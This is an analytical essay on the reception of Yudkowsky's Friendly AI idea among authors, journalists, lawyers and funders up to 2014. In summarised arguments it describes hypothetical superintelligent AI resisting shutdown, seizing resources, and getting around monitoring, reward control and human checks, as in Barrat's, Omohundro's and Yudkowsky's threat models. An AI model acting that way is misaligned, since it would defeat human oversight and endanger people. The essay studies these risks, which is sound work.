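Hall calls an AI without a conscience a superhuman psychopath, and he thinks somebody will almost certainly build one, probably within two decades, because armies do not want machines that question orders and companies want profit. But he doubts that such an AI could take over overnight. He estimates that only the world's top ten or so supercomputers could have run a human-level mind in 2007, and nobody had the software. An AI as good as a human computer scientist would add just one more scientist to a field that already had many. He therefore expects about ten years to pass between the first general, self-improving AIs and AIs significantly more capable than people.

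He also predicted that early human-level AIs would work as secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. Programming was one of the first skilled jobs AI did well, which removes one of his reasons for expecting a slow start.

Hall is hopeful because he thinks clever agents have good reasons to behave well. He points out that career criminals tend to be less intelligent than average and that lying and stealing pay only in the short term. AIs could also live indefinitely, so they could not expect to die before anyone found them out. He also appeals to the economic law of comparative advantage. Suppose a skilled worker can make eight widgets or four doohickeys in an hour, while Joe can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day, the skilled worker makes 64 widgets and Joe makes eight doohickeys. If they swap twelve widgets for the eight doohickeys, the skilled worker ends up with goods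 that would have taken eight and a half hours to make alone, and Joe has widgets that would have taken him twelve. Hall concludes that even far more productive AIs would gain by trading with people.

The arithmetic is correct, but it compares trade only with leaving Joe alone. If materials are scarce, the skilled worker might do better by taking Joe's workshop and running it four times as fast. Hall raises this objection earlier in the chapter, where he observes that any agent with a goal would rather use a resource for that goal than let another agent have it. Comparative advantage therefore protects Joe only if somebody stops the skilled worker from taking his workshop.

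Hall also considers Yudkowsky's problem of how an AI's good qualities can survive when it rewrites itself. He proposes starting with traits that an AI would keep for its own benefit, such as a knowledge of economics and the ability to give guarantees that others can trust. Surprisingly, he includes self-interest, because a community can reward and punish an agent that cares about its own future. This solution needs a community strong enough to punish the AI, which is why the slow start matters so much to his case. He also worries that if AIs become morally better than people, they might refuse to deal with us, and he thinks we would deserve it. But he hopes that machines will instead teach people morality as well as science.

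### Barrat's warning

The documentary filmmaker James Barrat became worried about AI while making a television film about *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In 2000 he interviewed Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who were both optimistic, and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, who told him that people would probably have to compete with superintelligent machines for survival, and would lose. Barrat then began to interview AI researchers, and published *Our Final Invention* in 2013. Danaylov (2013), in *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention*, calls it the most thorough book he has read against *The Singularity Is Near*.

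Barrat summarised his case in a 2014 interview, Smithsonian magazine's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*. He follows Omohundro in arguing that a self-improving machine will seek resources and resist being switched off, whether its goal is to explore space or to pick stocks. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that an AI neither loves nor hates you, "but you are made of atoms it can use for something else". The only mention of Friendly AI comes when Barrat says, without explaining the term, that MIRI is working on "friendly" AI.

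The interview emphasizes danger from the headline on. The headline and the picture below it, from a *Terminator* film, suggest a revolt, whereas Yudkowsky's remark describes indifference. Barrat's own examples also move between revolt and indifference, because he expects people to use AI as a weapon and expects the weapons to turn against us. Unlike Yudkowsky, he focuses much of his attention on harm that occurs before AI reaches human level, including mass surveillance by the National Security Agency and drones that kill without a human decision.

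Barrat has a good reply to Kurzweil's idea that people will merge with machines. He says that people are not reliably safe, and that nobody knows what happens to a person's ethics when their intelligence rises. People also have a biological basis for aggression, which machines lack, so greater intelligence might make them more aggressive.

As a remedy, he suggests an international body like the one that monitors nuclear energy, but in partnership with companies. He also wants AI developers to hold their own version of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. The AAAI panel had already held one in 2009 and concluded that there was little to fear.

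### Tegmark's particles

Barrat doubted that programmers could give a machine a moral sense, because people disagree about morality. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked whether anyone could define a suitable goal even if people agreed. In *Our Mathematical Universe* (2014), he credits Yudkowsky with the term Friendly AI and considers the possibility of an owner ceding control to one. In September 2014 he wrote a short paper on the difficulties, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, which defines a Friendly AI as a superintelligence designed to safeguard humanity and its values.

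Tegmark first questions whether an AI would keep its goal as it became more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Omohundro argued that it would, because changing a goal is a bad way to achieve it. Tegmark answers that an AI must also improve its understanding of the world, and might then discover that its goal makes no sense. In his example, programmers tell an AI to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance, but then discovers that there are no souls. Other goals, such as making human life as meaningful as possible, might also turn out to make no sense.

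This is a real problem for Friendly AI, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom had listed it as a research topic. The AI in the example finds that its goal no longer refers to anything, which is different from rejecting the goal. Its makers have not told it what to do next.

Tegmark's second argument that an AI's goals might change is weaker. He writes that evolution "designed" people to spread their genes, but people understand this and use contraceptives. A Friendly AI might likewise come to find its human-given goal banal and look for loopholes in it. But evolution gave people a desire for sex and a taste for sweet food, which used to result in spreading their genes, rather than the goal of spreading them. People who use contraceptives are still pursuing what they want. The comparison shows that a designer can aim at one goal and install another, as Yudkowsky had argued with the smiling faces, but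 not that a machine will abandon a goal it actually has.

The paper's main question is whether any final goal can be precise in a universe made of particles. A chess computer has a precise goal because the game has rules and an end, but a superintelligence might shape the whole future of the universe. Tegmark argues that, leaving quantum effects aside, a fully defined goal would specify how every particle should be arranged at the end of time. But there may be no end of time, and an arrangement reached earlier would usually not last. Programmers might instead score how good every possible arrangement is, but there are more than a googolplex of them, a number too large to write out. Most contain no stars, planets or people, so human experience doesn't help in judging how good they are.

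Some quantities can be defined exactly in terms of particles. Tegmark lists several that an AI could maximise:

- entropy, a measure of disorder, which would leave the universe uniform and unchanging
- the share of all matter that takes the form of one organism, such as humans or *E. coli* bacteria
- causal entropy, which roughly measures how many future possibilities remain open
- the AI's ability to predict the future
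- the computing capacity of the universe
- the amount of consciousness, if one theory of how to measure it is right

None of these is what people want. Even consciousness fails as a goal, since ten billion people in unbearable pain might have more of it than nine billion happy ones. Tegmark adds that humans are a historical accident and not the best solution to any well-defined problem in physics, so an AI with a rigorous goal could probably do better by replacing them. The goal of turning matter into humans is a partial exception, but the AI might pursue it by filling the universe with unconscious bodies.

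Tegmark asks for more precision than a goal needs. A goal can be about how events unfold, so it does not require a final state. A person can also sensibly prefer a world with happy children to one without them, without ranking every arrangement of dust. His argument is strongest against an AI that maximises a score, because such an AI searches for extreme cases, where a vague definition is most likely to fail. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal would let the AI work out the details from people's considered wishes, but programmers would still have to tell it which particles count as a person and what counts as a wish.

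### The Summits and the magazines

Many journalists encountered Friendly AI at the Singularity Summits, annual conferences that the Singularity Institute ran from 2006. Reason (2007), an American magazine, covered the second Summit, which drew about 600 people to San Francisco. It clearly stated the institute's aim that any AI more intelligent than people should be friendly to them. It also asked whether a superintelligence might turn the whole Earth, including people, into "computronium", matter arranged for computing. It relied on Yudkowsky to explain the idea of the Singularity.

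By October 2009 the Summit had moved to New York and grown to 800 people, and Forbes (2009) treated Kurzweil as the event's main figure. The reporter was interested in the financial angle and had lunch with two hedge fund managers who had flown in from London because they thought the Singularity vital to long-term investment. The sceptics in the article, including a Berkeley doctoral student in computer science who had not attended the Summit, objected to the Singularity as a whole.

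Carl Zimmer wrote about the New York meeting for *Scientific American*. He describes Chalmers on stage in a black leather coat, with the hair and beard of a heavy metal fan, and assures readers that Chalmers "was not, in fact, insane". In the scene, Chalmers considers whether a person whose mind runs on a computer would still be the same person. Chalmers had also thought hard about how to give machines good values, but immortality was a more appealing subject for a magazine story.

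The institute's own people encouraged this mixture of hope and fear. Michael Vassar, then its president, said at the 2010 Summit that "either you and everyone you love are going to be killed by robots" or you will live forever. Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010* opened with the quotation. Friendly AI was meant to influence which of the two happens, but the quotation leaves out how anyone might do that.

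The Canadian magazine Maisonneuve published the clearest explanation in the sample in August 2010. The article asks readers to picture a superintelligence built to make paperclips. It has nothing against you, but it can rearrange your atoms into paperclips, so you would consider it an Unfriendly AI unless you had "an office-supply fetish". The article then credits Yudkowsky with urging research on Friendly AI. It also describes the institute's habit of worrying with amusement, reporting that its people greeted each alarming new scenario by saying that now they were really beginning to worry.

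*Time* had a much larger audience. Lev Grossman wrote its cover story of 21 February 2011, "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", and the contents page said that humans and machines would soon merge. Grossman began with Kurzweil's appearance on a television game show in 1965 and called the Singularity a serious hypothesis. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, was pleased with the generally favourable coverage. The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future* picked out five predictions from the story, listing merging with machines and living forever before the possibility that machines would turn on people. Fight Aging!'s *In 2045, the End of Aging?* (2011) quoted the article on Kurzweil's timetable for ending old age.

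Mic's *Human Immortality*, a report on the seventh Summit, held in San Francisco in 2012, also puts friendly AI after other topics. Its headline is about living forever, and it opens with quotations from speakers. After remarks about death and the human genome, one speaker calls solving the problem of friendly AI "the key to saving the world".

Such coverage made it easy to mistake Yudkowsky for one of Kurzweil's followers. The science writer John Horgan did so when he interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, and he admits in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that the conversation went badly as a result. By the time he wrote the article, Horgan no longer saw Yudkowsky as anyone's follower, but he still found his beliefs preposterous.

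The roboticist Alan Winfield, writing in *The Guardian* in 2014, thought the subject was receiving too much attention. He compared the difficulty of building human-level AI with that of travelling faster than light, and wrote that people should be "cautious and prepared" but need not obsess about superintelligence. The comparison was poor even then, because known physics rules out faster-than-light travel, whereas every human brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible. AI has since come much closer to human level than any spacecraft has to the speed of light. But Winfield's practical advice was close to that of Chalmers, who also expected most people to work on other things.

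### A proposal for public money

Newspapers also brought the subject to the attention of John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University. In 2009 *The New York Times* published "The Coming Superbrain" in May and "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man" in July, the same month the AAAI panel presented its much calmer conclusions. In *Accelerating AI*, an essay in his university's law review, McGinnis (2010) cites both articles as signs that fear might lead to regulation. He argues that the US government should fund research on Friendly AI instead.

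Unlike most of the journalists, McGinnis defines the term, describing a Friendly AI as one that "will not use its autonomy to become a danger to mankind". He took the idea from *Creating Friendly AI* but deliberately set a lower standard. Yudkowsky's AI would also try to relieve involuntary suffering, while McGinnis asked only that an AI not harm people or limit their freedom, through malice or stupidity.

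McGinnis argues that a ban would fail. Countries that gave up AI would give a military advantage to those that did not, and the worst governments would be the least likely to comply. Inspectors already struggle to verify limits on nuclear weapons, which require rare materials and large facilities. AI would be harder to inspect, because researchers can work on it in a garage and reach it by many routes. Bill Joy had suggested that scientists take an oath not to do dangerous work. McGinnis replies that many would refuse, that governments and companies would tempt the rest to break it, and that even honest scientists could not tell which discoveries would matter. Kurzweil had also argued against giving up whole technologies, but he trusted the market.

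McGinnis wanted the government to fund Friendly AI the way the National Institutes of Health fund medicine. Panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would choose projects that both advanced AI and included suitable safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it produced results. He preferred this to detailed rules because officials did not know what to require. He doubted that a prize would work because nobody could say clearly enough what a finished Friendly AI would look like. He agreed with Tegmark on this but drew a more practical conclusion. He also hoped that friendly systems with a head start could help guard against unfriendly ones, and that AI would help governments foresee the effects of other new technologies.

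McGinnis noted that his advice differed from the institute's, which seemed to want the government not to intervene. He was also much less worried. He thought people feared AI mainly because they imagined it with a human will to power, and he considered indifference "much more easily cured" than malice, since programmers could tell a machine to weigh human values. Yudkowsky agreed about the will to power but thought that indifference was the danger and that nobody yet knew how to cure it.

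This disagreement matters for McGinnis's proposal to fund progress in AI and safety together. If safeguards are easy, the programme will get both. If they are hard, it may speed up AI while the safeguards fall behind, and reviewers who cannot define a Friendly AI may not notice. They could still judge smaller pieces of work, such as a method for checking that an AI keeps its goal when its code changes. A programme that funded only such work would have kept most of what McGinnis wanted with less risk.

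## How accurately outside writers described the idea

McGinnis deliberately asked less of a Friendly AI than Yudkowsky did. Other outside writers also changed the idea, but attributed their versions to Yudkowsky. Some of these changes were harmless abridgements, but others mattered more because the writers went on to criticise a view that the Singularity Institute did not hold.

| Writer | Portrayal | Verdict |
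|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Designers should build friendliness in from the start | Fair |
| Russell and Norvig | Friendliness is a desire not to harm humans | Simplified |
| Russell and Norvig | The challenge is mechanism design, with checks and balances | Wrong about Yudkowsky, though reasonable as their own opinion |
| Wallach and Allen, as a reviewer reports them | Advocates of Friendly AI may want to calm fears | Partly fair to the 2001 monograph, wrong about the 2008 chapter |
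| Allen | Techno-optimists expect machines to be friendly | Fair to Kurzweil, wrong if applied to the institute |
| Keiper and Schulman | A short list of harms defines friendliness | Wrong |
| Chalmers | The 2008 chapter aims for "provably friendly AI" | Simplified |
| Various journalists | Friendly AI belongs with Kurzweil's forecasts | Wrong |

### Mechanism design and the desire not to harm

Russell and Norvig describe Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, in three sentences. Much of their description is accurate. Yudkowsky does want friendliness in the design from the start, and he warns that nobody can add it to a finished machine. Their call for utility functions that stay friendly matches his hope for an AI that remains "knowably stable in its goals" while it rewrites its own code.

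But they also conclude that "the challenge is one of mechanism design" and that AI systems should evolve "under a system of checks and balances". Mechanism design normally takes what people want as given and looks for rules under which their self-interest does no damage. A standard example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Nobody gains by bidding more or less than the item is worth to them, so even greedy bidders bid honestly, though the auction does not make them any less greedy.

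Yudkowsky wanted to choose what the machine wants because he expected a superintelligence to get around any rules people set for it. In the chapter, he writes that designers cannot assume they can monitor an AI against its will, threaten it with military force or keep control of its reward button. The only protection he calls indispensable is an AI that does not want to hurt people.

In the 2001 monograph, Yudkowsky had also considered whether a population of AIs could keep its own members in check. He tells designers to make the cautious assumption that a single unFriendly AI among millions could do severe damage, rather than the optimistic one that a major unFriendly act would need a majority vote. He adds that evolving a diverse population of AIs would make Friendliness substantially harder to achieve.

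The 2008 chapter gives checks and balances a slightly larger role. If AIs improve slowly and no single one can cause a global catastrophe, it may be enough for most of them to be Friendly. Laws might then require researchers to report their methods or penalise them for damage. But Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps in intelligence were more likely, so he planned mainly for the case where the first AI has to be Friendly.

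LessWrong readers debated the textbook passage in 2011 and proposed three explanations for it. Russell and Norvig might have misread the chapter, disagreed with it without saying so, or used loose language for beginners. The last is the least likely because, as one LessWrong reader pointed out, an earlier chapter of the textbook has a five-page explanation of mechanism design, so students would take the term in its technical sense.

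It is harder to tell whether Russell and Norvig misread Yudkowsky or disagreed with him without saying so. Their sentence about mechanism design begins with "Thus" and does not attribute the conclusion to him, so they may have been giving their own view. The reader who suspected this agreed with them, arguing that a coalition of people and machines can take in a rogue AI as a member, whereas a single dominant AI would have to defeat it. Silent disagreement therefore seems a little more likely than a misreading, but a student can't tell which opinions are Yudkowsky's and which are Russell and Norvig's.

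By January 2013, the confusion had spread to Wikipedia, whose article on Friendly AI quoted the whole passage to describe the idea, including the part about mechanism design. The article's own opening was closer to Yudkowsky's idea, describing superintelligent agents that "reliably implement human values".

Russell and Norvig's definition of friendliness as "a desire not to harm humans" has a smaller fault, which is that it omits Yudkowsky's wish for the machine to do good as well. The monograph introduces Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions", and in the chapter he expects a Friendly AI with advanced nanotechnology to get rid of disease in general. A machine that desired only not to harm people could satisfy that desire by doing nothing. "Desire" is the right word, though, because Yudkowsky did not mean a rule that the machine obeys reluctantly. The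 definition also keeps the part he considered indispensable, so it is simplified rather than wrong.

### Whether the advocates wanted to calm people down

In *Book review*, the Bayesian Investor reviewer thought Wallach and Allen were confused when they wondered whether advocates of Friendly AI were trying to "quell apprehension" about AI. If the reviewer described their view accurately, their guess fits the 2001 monograph better than the reviewer acknowledged.

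A large part of the monograph argues against common fears. Yudkowsky writes that an AI will not resent its makers or rebel like an oppressed tribe, because resentment and selfishness are products of human evolution. He complains that people bring up the literal-minded djinn far more often than the likelihood and seriousness of that failure justify. He also had a practical reason to reassure the public, since he thought that if the idea that AI is evil spread, it would probably hinder the institute's efforts to promote its theory. But he does think there are things to worry about, and he complains that Hollywood has taught people to worry about the wrong ones.

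Hall had made a related mistake in *Beyond AI*, where he counted Yudkowsky among those who think AIs will lack humanity's baser instincts and so need no moral restraints. Yudkowsky did think AIs would lack those instincts, but he did not infer that they need no moral restraints, and it does not follow. He held that complex human traits will not appear in a machine's code by themselves. Those traits include kindness, which is why he wrote a long book about how to build it.

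Yudkowsky had dropped most of the reassurance from his account of Friendly AI by 2008. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls that he too used to argue that developers who delay for safety will lose to those who do not care about it. He stopped when he understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me", and he writes that his childhood technophilia broke at that moment. *Moral Machines* came out the following year, so its question about calming fears was already out of date.

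Allen was more careful in 2011 than a quick reading suggests. He writes that many Singularitarians assume a lot, and that "the techno-optimists among them" also believe the machines "will be essentially friendly to human beings". That is a fair description of Kurzweil and Hall. But in the next sentence he says that "friendly A.I." will require considerable scientific progress, and a newspaper reader could easily conclude that this was the optimists' name for what they expected. Allen and Wallach made that mistake even easier in 2012 by naming the Singularity Institute as the leading example of singularitarians.

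Allen's techno-optimists believe that a superintelligence will be friendly, whereas people at the institute expected it to be dangerous by default. In his chapter, Yudkowsky urges readers not to look for reasons why an arbitrary powerful process would turn out friendly. Before the 1960s, he notes, many biologists expected natural selection to produce nice outcomes and invented elaborate explanations of why it would. They were disappointed, because natural selection doesn't work toward such outcomes. Yudkowsky feared that AI researchers would reason in the same way, and he called the mistaken belief that an AI will be friendly "an obvious path to global catastrophe".

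Allen's remark about scientific progress is not an objection to Yudkowsky either. At the end of the chapter, Yudkowsky writes that the necessary knowledge is scattered across decision theory, evolutionary biology, probability theory and several other fields, and that no curriculum brings it together. He suspects researchers would need about ten years of training to make real progress, and he wants them to start long before anyone urgently needs the results.

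### The list of harms in *The New Atlantis*

In The New Atlantis, Keiper and Schulman define friendliness in Yudkowsky's words. A friendly being "does what you ask", does not cause "involuntary pain, death, [bodily] alteration, or violation of personal environment", and tries to do something about such things when it sees them. The quotations are genuine, but they come from two places in the 2001 monograph, 235 pages apart. The first two parts of the definition are in the glossary at the back, and the third is in an early section on the Singularity.

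Neither the glossary entry nor the early section describes the standard that Yudkowsky wanted an AI to end up with. The glossary entry begins with "Intuitively", and the early section ends by saying that such material "forms only a very small part" of the design. Elsewhere in the monograph, Yudkowsky writes that a similar summary is meant to make sense to people, not to a young AI. The FAQ calls such descriptions "interim results".

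In "The Actual Definition of Friendliness", a section that begins on page 177, Yudkowsky divides a human being into three layers: the traits that nearly everyone shares, the abilities and feelings that vary in strength from person to person, and each individual's own beliefs. He wants the AI's morality to rest on the first two, combined across all of humanity. Selfish preferences mostly cancel out, because each person's selfishness favours somebody different. Altruistic preferences point in similar directions and reinforce one another, like the waves in a laser beam.

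He illustrates this with a boy who wants all of a candy bar and a girl who wants to split it evenly. Giving the boy three quarters would be halfway between their demands, but it would not be fair. Suppose that 95% of humanity considers equal shares fair, and that each person in the other 5% thinks it fairer to get the whole Solar System for themselves. The minority has no common position that could outweigh the majority's.

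In this scheme, the list of harms only tells the AI how to behave while it is still working out the rest. Keiper and Schulman therefore treated provisional rules as the final standard. They could have criticised much in the real definition, since Yudkowsky had sketched it only roughly and called the reasoning behind it "still very tentative". Their argument about ethics also leaves out coherent extrapolated volition, which had updated this part of the theory seven years before their essay.

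Keiper and Schulman are more accurate when they call the list almost identical to Asimov's first two laws. Both cover harm, failure to prevent harm, and requests from people. They acknowledge that the main difference is that Yudkowsky wants the machine to care about these things, whereas Asimov's robots look for loopholes. This difference is bigger than they suggest. In *Ghosts in the Machine*, Yudkowsky rejects the idea of a selfish AI with a conscience module that overrules it: "You just build the conscience, and that is the AI."

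Keiper and Schulman also overlook the word "involuntary". A doctor who gives a lethal injection to a dying patient who has asked for it would break Asimov's First Law. Yudkowsky uses this case to question a flat ban on killing, and suggests that death may be wrong only when the person does not want to die. The word also matters in Keiper and Schulman's story of the robot babysitter. The child wants the ice cream, so any harm from the sugar is voluntary unless a young child's choice doesn't count. The list doesn't settle whether it counts, which is a real gap. But Keiper and Schulman ask instead how the robot could assure "the wellbeing of the child under Yudkowsky's definition", although the words they quoted are not a guarantee of wellbeing.

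Their other long quotation from the monograph is about films. Yudkowsky calls it "outright silly" to imagine that an AI would rebel out of hidden, burning resentment. In the next paragraph, he says that an AI that tries to exterminate humanity will not make speeches comparing people to dinosaurs. Keiper and Schulman join the two remarks into one sentence, so that "outright silly" describes the speeches instead. This does little harm in itself, but they infer that Yudkowsky's advanced machines will be "utterly unconcerned with either wiping out or reforming" human beings. He had just allowed that an AI might try to wipe people out, and his 2008 chapter treats an AI that is unconcerned about people as the danger.

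Keiper and Schulman also say that the goal is "infallible moral machines", but Yudkowsky writes near the end of the monograph that "the risk cannot be eliminated". He asks for a lower risk of failure than a human mind would pose if it were copied into a computer and enhanced to superintelligence. Chalmers makes a milder version of the same mistake when he writes that the 2008 chapter aims for "provably friendly AI". The chapter briefly suggests formal proof, but only to show that an AI's goals stay stable, not that they are benign.

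Yudkowsky gave some encouragement to readers who thought he was promising perfection. One of the first sections of the monograph describes a perfect Friendly AI that "creates zero risk and causes no anxiety in the programmers", though he presents it as an exercise for designers to do before they consider any trade-offs.

### Friendly AI and Kurzweil's Singularity

Journalists often treated Friendly AI as a detail of Kurzweil's forecasts. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both expected machines to surpass people, and both used the word "Singularity". They disagreed about what would cause it and what people should do.

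Kurzweil relied heavily on the growth of computing power and found it the most hopeful trend, but Yudkowsky saw it as a reason to worry. He thought futurists talked about hardware mainly because it is easy to measure. In the 2008 chapter, he suggests considering how much researchers need to understand before they can build an AI, an amount that falls as computers improve. Natural selection is the extreme case, since it produced human intelligence through enormous trial and error and no understanding. Faster computers therefore help people build an AI they do not understand, but do not obviously help them make it Friendly.

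They also disagreed about merging with machines. Yudkowsky did not object to enhancing human minds, but he doubted that it would happen before somebody built an AI. He argued that anyone able to scan a brain neuron by neuron and improve the copy would already have far more computing power than an AI needs, and probably a better understanding of the mind. He compared enhancing humans first to enlarging a living bird to the size of a Boeing 747, which would be harder than building the aeroplane from scratch.

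Journalists who merged Kurzweil's view with the institute's were wrong, but the institute had made the mistake easy. Kurzweil sat on its board and was a leading speaker at its conferences. Yudkowsky and colleagues, in their paper on catastrophic risks, also cite Kurzweil's 2005 book for the term "Singularity", though that book is about exponential trends and immortality.

### Why the idea was easy to get wrong

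Yudkowsky used an everyday word for a technical idea and marked the difference with a capital letter. The capital is lost in speech, and *The New York Times* printed "friendly A.I." in Allen's essay. Yudkowsky also blurred the two senses himself. In 2001 he explained the term through ordinary usage, as behaviour that a human "would roughly call 'friendly'". He also wrote of "Friendship architecture" and "Friendship programmers", although he said that he did not mean to copy human friendship. Keiper and Schulman missed his definition when they objected that a machine without human longings "cannot be our friend", but their mistake was somewhat understandable, given how he used the word.

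The monograph's glossary also lists three meanings of "Friendly AI": the field of study, an AI designed to be Friendly, and an AI that is currently Friendly. A sentence about the prospects for Friendly AI might therefore be about a research programme or about how machines will behave, and Allen's readers could easily have confused the two.

Yudkowsky's views also changed between 2001 and 2008, while the old text stayed in circulation. McGinnis relied on the monograph, which does oppose regulation, and thought the institute wanted the government to stay out. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky still would not argue for restrictions on supercomputers, but he said that he would not put much effort into fighting them. He also wanted "considerably more funding than presently exists", as multi-year grants for young scientists already interested in the problem. He feared that a sudden large increase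 in funding would attract researchers who had no such interest. His position was more cautious than McGinnis's proposal, but he was not asking the government to stay out.

Many outsiders worked from a single text, and the texts did little to direct them to the others. Russell and Norvig cited the 2008 chapter, while Keiper and Schulman took their definition from the 2001 monograph. The chapter's references include Russell and Norvig's textbook but neither the monograph nor *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, and Yudkowsky writes that, as far as he can tell, there are no major works on the subject to cite. Its readers would not have learned from it that he had proposed an answer to the question of what an AI should value. The monograph, in turn, carried no warning that he had since replaced the text. The institute later reissued it under the institute's new name, with a title page that explains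 the name change but does not mention the replacement.

The monograph's preface made selective reading more likely. In it, Yudkowsky recommends reading the whole work, but directs people who want a quick answer to the FAQ and suggests the glossary for unfamiliar terms. Anyone who looked up "Friendliness" in the glossary found the list of harms. Yudkowsky begins the section containing the actual definition by telling readers who skipped to it to "forget it" and read the rest first.

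## How seriously the idea was taken

Writers who misdescribed Friendly AI sometimes took it more seriously than those who described it accurately. Keiper and Schulman mistook Yudkowsky's provisional rules for his final standard, but they wrote a whole essay arguing against them. Some journalists described the aim correctly but wrote mostly about immortality.

Taking an idea seriously can mean citing it, disputing a particular premise, using its definitions and methods in new research, or supporting it with grants, posts and courses. By 2014 Friendly AI had been cited a fair number of times and had received some careful criticism, but few outsiders had built on it and it had very little funding.

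### Mentions and arguments

By 2014 outside writers in machine ethics, philosophy, computer science and law had cited Yudkowsky's texts, though a citation doesn't show how much of a text the writer had read. Chalmers's 2010 article has 427 citations in the database SciVal. That total includes citations from after 2014, and many may be for his discussion of consciousness or uploading. Citation databases are also a poor way to compare him with Yudkowsky, because they mostly track journals and academic books, and the institute published *Creating Friendly AI* itself.

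Arguments are harder to count. The best measure is the volume by Eden and colleagues, because its editors asked critics to answer the chapters in print. It has 20 chapters, and *The Singularity Hypothesis*, the table of contents on co-editor Eric Steinhart's website, lists 21 replies. In *“Singularity Hypotheses” Published*, MIRI counts four of the chapters as the work of its researchers and research associates, though one of them is by Yampolskiy and Fox, and only Fox was affiliated with MIRI. Hanson, Vallverdú and Allen each answered one of the other three. Yudkowsky and Anissimov wrote two of the replies to other people's chapters, so people outside MIRI wrote most of the chapters and most of the replies.

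Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, recalls that the editors invited virtually every scientist and philosopher who had studied the subject, then asked known critics for short rebuttals. The 21 replies therefore show that critics would argue when asked, but not that they would have chosen the topic themselves. Only five chapters are in the book's section on the dangers of superintelligence. The proportion was lower still in Chalmers's symposium, where three of the 26 commentaries were mainly about safety.

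### Sorting one bibliography

The institute's *AI risk bibliography (draft)*, compiled in 2012, gives a rough idea of who was writing about the subject and where. It runs from an 1863 newspaper piece by Samuel Butler to papers still in press. It has 29 entries for 2008 to 2011, from the year of Yudkowsky's chapter to the last full year before the list was compiled. The table counts an entry as the institute's if at least one author had a post or research affiliation there around that time, and it lists Goertzel separately as a borderline case.

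| Where the work appeared | Institute | Goertzel | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed journal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Conference proceedings | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Conference talk only | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Book, chapter or textbook | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Magazine or law review | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Self-published or unpublished | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 2 | 13 |

Ten of the 29 works went through peer review, if all the conference proceedings count as peer-reviewed: three of the institute's 14 and seven of the outsiders' 13. Only Chalmers's article appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Two people wrote five of the outsiders' works, three by the AI researcher Mark Waser and two by Hall. Two of the outsiders' titles contain the words "Friendly AI", and both are hostile. Thomas Blake, Bernd Stahl and Ben Fairweather argued in 2008 that it "won't work", and Waser proposed an alternative in 2011 that he called "simpler,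 safer, and wiser".

The list is biased towards the institute, whose staff knew their own reports best. It deliberately omits most of machine ethics, and it also lacks both essays in *The New Atlantis*. Counting its entries gives the leading textbook the same weight as an unpublished note. Such a count is better evidence of the institute's publishing habits than of the size of its audience.

### Research, money and teaching

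The outsiders who worked most closely with Yudkowsky's concepts, including Waser and Goertzel, were mostly trying to replace them. Goertzel proposed blended volition as a rival to coherent extrapolated volition. Allen and Wallach saw the value of work on stable goals but did not take it up themselves.

Anyone who wanted to work on Friendly AI would have struggled to find a starting point. In October 2013, twelve years after the monograph, Yudkowsky said in a conversation about strategy that his next task was to describe a set of open problems in the field, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook (Open Philanthropy, 2013). The institute had started to hold technical workshops by then, and one in November 2012 had led to new work in mathematical logic. But *The AI Safety Landscape* (Peter, 2016) reports that in mid-2014 Yudkowsky was still complaining that virtually nobody outside MIRI worked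 on existential risks from AI. Peter found the complaint somewhat plausible.

The institute's budget for 2009 was $541,080. Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, had a richer patron. *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, describes a 2005 gift to the university of more than £70 million, then the largest in its history, a small part of which paid for the centre. That gave the study of human extinction an academic base, but the centre covered many subjects besides AI. The best evidence of teaching is the three and a half pages in Russell and Norvig's textbook, which is much less than a course.

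### Karnofsky's assessment

The most thorough outside judgement of the Singularity Institute came from GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities. Donors had repeatedly asked GiveWell what it thought of the institute. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run GiveWell, wrote on its blog in June 2010 that he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors, but was open to changing his mind and would attend that year's Summit (GiveWell, 2010). He then discussed the institute at length with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported it. In the published exchange (GiveWell, 2011), Karnofsky heard that Moshe Looks, an AI researcher at Google, had told developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

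Karnofsky (2012) posted his full assessment, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, on LessWrong on 11 May 2012. He wrote that GiveWell would not recommend the institute, and that he personally thought its work would increase the risk of extinction, if it affected that risk at all.

1. A "Friendly" superintelligence would itself be extremely dangerous. Karnofsky imagines that 100 of the most intelligent and experienced people in the world have checked the argument that its goals are safe. He still puts the chance of disaster above 90%, because the goals might be wrong, the formal definition might not capture them, or the AI might misunderstand the world. He quotes a comparison with cryptography, where proofs of security still turn out to be mistaken after decades of practice.

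2. The institute ignored a safer kind of AI. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought an AGI could work in the same way, as a tool that calculates which action would be best and shows people the answer, where an agent would carry the action out. People could then use the tool to study how to build a safe agent.

3. The institute's scenario needed too many things to go as it expected. Karnofsky thought it over 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unFriendly goals would end up seeming meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. Programmers, he noted, often judge a program's intelligence by whether it does what they want, so friendliness might come along with success.

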